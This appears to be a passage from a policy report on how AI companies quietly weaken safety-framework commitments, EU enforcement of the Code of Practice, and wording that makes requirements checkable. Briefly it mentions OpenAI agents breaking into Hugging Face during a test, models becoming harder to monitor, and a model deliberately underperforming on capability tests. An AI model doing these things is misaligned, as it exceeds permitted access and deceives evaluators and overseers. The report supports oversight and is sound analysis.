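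Zhu counted more than 14,000 words in Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite from February 2026, yet 58 of the version's 86 material changes were silent on the strict count. Anthropic published no redline for that version. It published one for the next version, and the redline marked all five material changes, while the two prose summaries left two of them silent on the strict count. A redline doesn't label a change as a weakening, though, so readers still have to work that out. Zhu wants regulators to require a list of every material change with its direction.

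Across the 12 pairs combined, companies weakened, removed or moved to another document 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments are also counted. Neither figure measures the net effect on safety, because a new promise to publish a report counts as much as a deleted promise to pause training.

Weakenings were also less visible than strengthenings. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were invisible, but on the lenient count the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to give some hint of either kind of change, but they more often left out the direction or substance of weakenings. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

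### How reliable the figures are

Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all of the repeat coding. Zhu, who wrote the codebook and knew the hypothesis, settled the disagreements, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and two of the eight pairs came from Anthropic's policy.

The coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether a company had announced it fully or partly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two further Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

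This affects the lenient rate far more than the strict one. Before Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, the lenient rate was 53% and the strict rate was 67%. The strict rate hardly changed afterwards, so "roughly two-thirds" is a reasonable estimate, but the lenient rate of 30% depends heavily on how generous the coder is.

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the test treats every change as independent, and changes in the same revision share authors and a changelog. The gap appears in seven of the eight pairs, though some of these contain only two or four strengthenings.

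### From numbers to descriptions

In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 (2025), from September, covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, and it replaces the 2x example and the 2020-2024 baseline with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

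The "2x" was only an example, but it gave outsiders a figure to argue from. The fixed baseline mattered too, because by 2028 "historical rates" could include several years that AI had already accelerated, which would make a further increase look smaller. Removing "can" also means that a model able to speed up research doesn't reach the threshold until someone has used it that way. According to Zhu, Google announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions.

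The same revision weakened the commitment to update safety cases. Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an appropriate level, for models that reach certain thresholds. Under version 2.0, the safety case for a released model "will be updated through red-teaming" and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". An outsider who learned that Google had never updated a safety case could have called it a breach of version 2.0, but not of version 3.0.

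The two edits above made version 3.0 vaguer, but Google also tightened other provisions. It committed to updating the framework at least once a year instead of reviewing it "periodically", and it extended the review of safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research thresholds.

Zhu's appendix quotes changes by other companies.

| Company and date of new version | Earlier text | Later text | Company's own account |
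|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No mention |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
| Meta, April 2026 | No external release of a model at the "high" risk level | Release allowed with strong evidence that safeguards lower the risk | Stated plainly |
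| xAI, June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK | Each risk must be acceptable under xAI's criteria, with a margin | None published |

Meta's change is arguably the most serious in the table, and Meta announced it. Disclosure lets people object to a weaker commitment, but doesn't prevent a company from adopting one. xAI's old limit was lax, since a model could be dishonest in 49% of cases and still pass. The new wording could turn out to be stricter, but outsiders can no longer tell from the MASK score whether xAI has met its own condition.

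Companies also change their texts without issuing a new version. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with another, also numbered 1.1, that no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The difference between what a model can do and what it has done decided a case at Anthropic in November 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research. One way to meet it is for AI to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which three things must hold:

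- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- Automated research must be a plausible cause of much of the increase.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

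Anthropic had edited this threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to reach because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. In April the company ruled that reading out. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate level. Anthropic said on the policy page that the April edits did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's own changelog.

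On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On Anthropic's own account, then, the threshold would not have been met if the policy had said only "observe", without "or expect". It would probably not have been met under Google's current wording, "has been used", either.

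A threshold based on expectation allows safeguards to start before the danger arrives, but it is much harder to check. Five days before the filing was amended, the independent evaluator METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate supports the company's finding, but it covers a narrower set of abilities than the policy does. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. If the company had reported that it did not expect a doubling, outsiders would have had little basis for disputing it.

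Meeting the threshold has modest consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic then commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to the policy, these include keeping logs of all critical AI development work and researching stronger security, but roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

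Before the February rewrite, the policy included a promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its security. Anthropic dropped unilateral promises of this kind, arguing that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. This is a serious argument about the pause, but it has no bearing on how the company should list its changes, and Anthropic (2026) had presented version 3.0 as a way to increase "transparency and accountability".

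### The Code under enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

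Several companies have since published new documents. Anthropic issued its compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI also outlined how its practices align with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two sets of commitments, which makes changes harder to follow. For instance, when Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy, it moved its promises on security audits to the compliance framework, and Zhu found no mention of the move in Anthropic's account of the revision.

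The Code's wording seems to be pulling company frameworks towards the same level, from above as well as below. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* raised the recommended security for models that reach its misuse thresholds. The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states, almost exactly the groups in the Code's minimum security goal. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, also points out that Google now starts to assess and reduce some risks at an earlier stage. (The phrases "historical rates" and "may be updated" are still there.)

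Microsoft, by contrast, had promised to discuss its framework every six months but then adopted a twelve-month interval, which is also the Code's minimum for assessing a framework. xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase from the Code's drafts. The companies may have had other reasons, but a minimum in a voluntary code can give companies that exceed it an excuse to weaken their commitments.

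The Commission's best-known enforcement step so far is a set of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had been involved in widely reported incidents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

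Published frameworks seldom contain the information requested in these questions, but the Commission still depends on the companies to provide it. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results for itself. They also want it to follow up its questions, where necessary, by using its stronger powers, which range from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market.

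### Is interpretation restoring the lost detail?

Official interpretation has begun with how companies organise themselves. Commitment 8 of the Code covers responsibility for systemic risk within a company. Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The other two measures cover resources, such as staff and computing power, and a "healthy risk culture".

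On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these measures. It applies the usual methods of EU law, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words and then considering their context and purpose. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

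The checklist restores some of the detail the Code lost when its drafters removed the indicators for internal responsibilities. An official could use it to ask a company who owns a given risk and who provides independent assurance. But its items are recommendations, so a company that misses one has not necessarily broken the Code.

A checklist of responsibilities can't fill the larger gaps, which concern evaluations and thresholds. A company could assign all four roles perfectly and still choose a very high limit, a small safety margin or an easy test. As with the European standards for high-risk systems, company procedures came first, perhaps because it is easier to agree on who should make a decision than on how much risk is acceptable.

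Others have offered detail without official authority. METR (2025) published an example of a complete safety framework, based mainly on the Code, that any developer can copy. This could help a small company write specific commitments, but a company that prefers vague ones can ignore it.

So far, companies have mostly interpreted thresholds themselves. Anthropic decided twice in 2026 what its own research threshold meant, and then decided that it had met that threshold. The AI Office has the power to question such decisions. Rulings on individual cases may eventually give "acceptable" risk a precise meaning, as they did for the general ban in European competition law. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently published no decision on whether a company's limit was too high.

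## Wording and procedures that keep a requirement checkable

The Code of Practice and California's SB 53 require companies to write their own safety plans and follow them. Regulators used this approach for meat plants and chemical works long before they applied it to AI, and researchers have compared it with the alternatives.

### Means, outcomes and processes

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A means-based rule prescribes equipment or steps, such as fitting an airbag. An outcome-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), a law review article, traces the idea of outcome-based rules back at least to the Code of Hammurabi. A process-based rule requires the firm to analyse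 its own hazards and write a plan, and usually to carry out that plan.

Means-based rules work best when firms are alike and their technology is stable, so one instruction suits them all. Outcome-based rules work best when the regulator can easily measure the harm or something closely correlated with it. Process-based rules make the most sense when neither condition holds. Frontier AI seems to fit this case, since its methods change within months and its worst possible harms are rare and hard to measure. Regulators therefore had a reason, apart from lobbying, to rely on company frameworks.

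The evidence from food safety is mixed. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which could not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests could, but the meat sometimes had to leave the plant before the results came back. In 1996 the department required each plant to identify the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point and monitor whether the limit was met. Salmonella in meat then fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven tracked bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that other causes may have contributed.

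Compliance was poor, however. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its inspectors were in the plants continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. A firm also has little reason to list a hazard that inspectors would never find on their own. The EU's AI Office faces the same difficulty with safety frameworks.

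An outcome-based rule needs a test that predicts the harm, and when the harm is rare even a perfect result may mean little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 dangerous prompts. If the question is whether it gives harmful answers 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 200, this result is almost 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If the question is whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate:

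(0.9995 ÷ 0.999)⁵²⁰ ≈ 1.3

A rule that allowed release after 520 clean answers would be easy to check but would offer almost no protection against a rare catastrophe.

### What engineers mean by "verifiable"

*ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the nine characteristics of a good requirement in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for systems and software engineering. A requirement is verifiable if someone can confirm it by an accepted method: inspection, analysis, demonstration or test. It is unambiguous if it has only one interpretation. A requirement with both characteristics is close to checkable, provided outsiders can see the evidence.

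*UOOR* (2025) found little guidance in the standard on making requirements verifiable, beyond the remark that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable". In an example from *The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019), "the query shall be processed in real time" is not good enough, and a response time of "one millisecond or less" is better. But the better version still doesn't specify whether the limit applies to every query or to the average, or how busy the system should be during the test.

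An older IEEE standard also called for the checking procedure to be finite and cost-effective, according to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012). This condition would rule out some attractive safety requirements, such as one that a model refuse to help a terrorist whatever the prompt, because there is no end to the prompts that would need checking.

*Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that searches for the kinds of vague wording the standard warns against, such as "as far as possible" and "sufficient". On average, 59% of its warnings were correct, and it found 82% of the real cases. A committee could run a search like this on every draft with very little effort, but it would have to read each flagged sentence, because many warnings would be false and some vague words are deliberate, like those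 in Europe's general ban on anti-competitive agreements.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

The three-page *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the verbs Internet engineers use to state requirements. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MAY marks an item as truly optional. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to ignore an item, but anyone doing so must first understand and weigh the full implications. Authors adopt these definitions by adding a standard sentence near the start of their document. Bradner also told them to use such words sparingly, and to require a particular method only when programs need it to work together.

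The definitions take almost no effort to include and prevent arguments about verbs, but they are less effective in safety rules. An internet program that violates a MUST may fail to communicate with other programs, so people notice. If an AI developer skips a test, its model works just as well. SHOULD also doesn't require a written explanation, so an outsider can't tell whether a developer weighed the implications of ignoring an item or just ignored it.

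### The test method and the state of the art

Naming the test method in the same clause as the threshold prevents a company from choosing a convenient test after it has seen the results. The American food rules partly do this by requiring a plant's plan to state, for each control point, the limit, the procedure for checking it and how often the plant will check. This makes the plan checkable but not necessarily strict, because the plant chooses all three.

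A fixed test also becomes easier to pass over time, as carmakers showed with Europe's laboratory driving cycle. NIST keeps the questions secret in the AI testing programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy reduces this problem but makes it harder for outsiders to spot bad questions.

The phrase "state of the art" needs a definition and someone with the authority to apply it. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 provides both for a similar phrase, "best available techniques". It defines each of the three words, and the European Commission collects data from governments, industry and environmental groups before adopting conclusions for each industry. These conclusions include emission ranges that local authorities must normally follow when they issue permits.

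The ranges created a new loophole, because an authority could set a plant's limit at the lenient end. A 2024 revision required authorities to set the strictest limits a plant can achieve. The procedure is also slow, since the Commission aimed to update its reference documents every eight years. For AI evaluations, the AI Office could instead publish a short list of accepted methods twice a year. That would take staff time, and companies might stop looking for better methods.

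### Numbers that will have to change

Drafters can put such numbers in an annex, name the official who updates them and set a date for the next review. The main rule then stays the same while the numbers change with the technology. In 1990 the US Congress told two agencies to list dangerous chemicals and regulate firms that hold more than a specified amount of them. The Environmental Protection Agency, one of the two, must review its list at least every five years.

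A review date doesn't guarantee a good list. Ammonium nitrate was on neither agency's list in 2013, when a stock of it exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The body that updates a rule can also weaken it, as the European Commission did with its multiplier for diesel emissions.

References to other documents raise a similar problem. Under the conventions in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), a dated reference means only the edition cited, while an undated one means the latest edition. The Texas law's reference to the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile works like an undated one, so NIST's staff can change what a company must do to qualify for protection without a vote in Texas. A dated reference would prevent this, but legislators would have to amend the law to adopt each improvement to the profile.

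### Departures and exemptions

A rule can set a default and let companies depart from it if they explain why in writing. This keeps some flexibility and gives an inspector a document to examine. For example, in non-binding guidance on safety plans, quoted by Coglianese and Lazer, the US Food and Drug Administration tells fish processors that they can use other control measures but are then "responsible for scientifically establishing their adequacy".

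*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to reports on AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, a developer that doesn't compare its model with human performance should explain why the comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer a different comparison. However, companies can give the same stock explanation every time. A drafter can limit this by listing acceptable reasons, which might include a lack of qualified experts but not a tight release schedule. Companies may also follow the default even where it suits them badly, because explaining a departure is too much trouble.

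Exemptions are harder to abuse when an outsider can test their conditions. Under the American chemical rules, an inspector can measure how much of a substance a firm holds. The firm may keep its stock just below the threshold, perhaps by splitting it between two sites, so the drafter also has to decide which stocks to add together. The Code of Practice's main condition for avoiding external evaluation, "similarly safe", is much harder to test than a weight.

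McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers can leave dangerous details out of a public report, but should show them to an independent third party and publish a statement from that reviewer. A reader can easily confirm that the statement exists, but its value depends on who chose the reviewer and how much time the reviewer had.

### Redlines and replies to comments

A redline lets readers find a deleted safeguard in minutes, and replies to comments give the official reason for the deletion. A 1993 presidential order on regulatory review required American agencies to identify the substantive changes they made to a rule after sending it to the White House, including those the White House had suggested. These disclosures cover only the last stage of drafting, but they show both what changed and who asked for it.

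Replying to comments takes more work than publishing redlines. The Code's second draft received 336 submissions. If each made ten points and each reply took 15 minutes, the replies would have taken 840 hours, or about five months of one person's time. Grouping similar points would reduce the work, though the summaries could leave out the specifics of a sharp objection. Replies can also omit the real reason for a decision. Redlines show what changed but don't identify which changes weaken a requirement.

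NIST has recently been inconsistent about publishing the comments it receives on drafts. It published those on its AI Risk Management Framework. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its call for comments on a January 2026 draft, says that NIST "does not plan to publish this feedback". In an August call for comments on another draft, NIST (2026) wrote only that it "may release comments". Publishing comments has few drawbacks once NIST has told contributors to leave out confidential information, as it did in August.

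### "Appropriate elicitation", redrafted twice

Suppose a draft rule reads: "The developer shall test the model with appropriate elicitation." Almost any test would satisfy it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration. Real policies are often more specific than this but still hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% for a clause that lists fine-tuning and other techniques to "avoid underestimating model capabilities" but gives no reason to think this effort would match a likely attacker's.

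The first redraft measures inputs:

> For each evaluation in Annex A, the developer shall allow ten attempts per task, give the model every tool that the released product will have, fine-tune a copy to stop it refusing, and spend at least 400 staff hours on elicitation. It shall log each change to the method and the effect on the score.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends a similar log. An inspector could use the log to catch a developer that ran each task once with a default prompt, and to see whether scores were still rising when the 400 hours ran out. Rising scores would suggest that the model can do more than the final score indicates.

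But this version has the same weakness as the Code's abandoned target for engineering hours, because the developer could spend the time badly, especially if a high score would delay its release. The list of techniques would also go out of date, so it belongs in an annex that somebody has to review.

The second redraft measures the outcome:

> Before release, a laboratory chosen by the regulator shall run the developer's test set-up on 200 tasks that the developer has not seen, and then run its own best set-up on the same tasks. If the laboratory's set-up scores more than 10 percentage points higher, the developer shall use the higher score in its risk assessment.

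This version would catch wasted hours and missing techniques alike, including techniques that no drafter had heard of. Chance has some effect on the result. Suppose the developer's set-up has a true success rate of 30% and the laboratory's has one of 45%. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 4.8 points:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048

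The laboratory would then find a gap of more than 10 points about 85% of the time. If both set-ups had a true rate of 30%, it would find such a gap less than 2% of the time.

A developer could game this version by giving the laboratory a better set-up than it used for its own reported results, so the rule should require identical set-ups. The developer could also limit the laboratory's time or access to the model. The hardest problem is a laboratory that is bad at elicitation, because two weak set-ups can produce similarly low scores for a dangerous model. The same could happen if the model deliberately underperforms in both runs.

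Kaur's method shows how much the laboratory's skill matters. If the laboratory finds a large gap for 90% of badly tested models and 10% of well-tested ones, a result with no large gap reduces the odds of bad testing by a factor of nine. If the first figure is only 20%, the factor is about 1.1, and the re-test is hardly worth paying for. A regulator could measure this skill by occasionally sending the laboratory a model whose abilities another team has already drawn out, without revealing which model it is.

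The regulator should also pay the laboratory, perhaps from a fee on developers, because auditors who depend on their clients for work have a reason to be lenient. This makes the second version considerably more expensive than the first, and outside access adds to the risk of theft. The extra cost is easiest to justify for the most capable models. For the rest, the regulator could require the log and re-test a random quarter of releases, as long as developers must submit their own results before learning which models it has picked.
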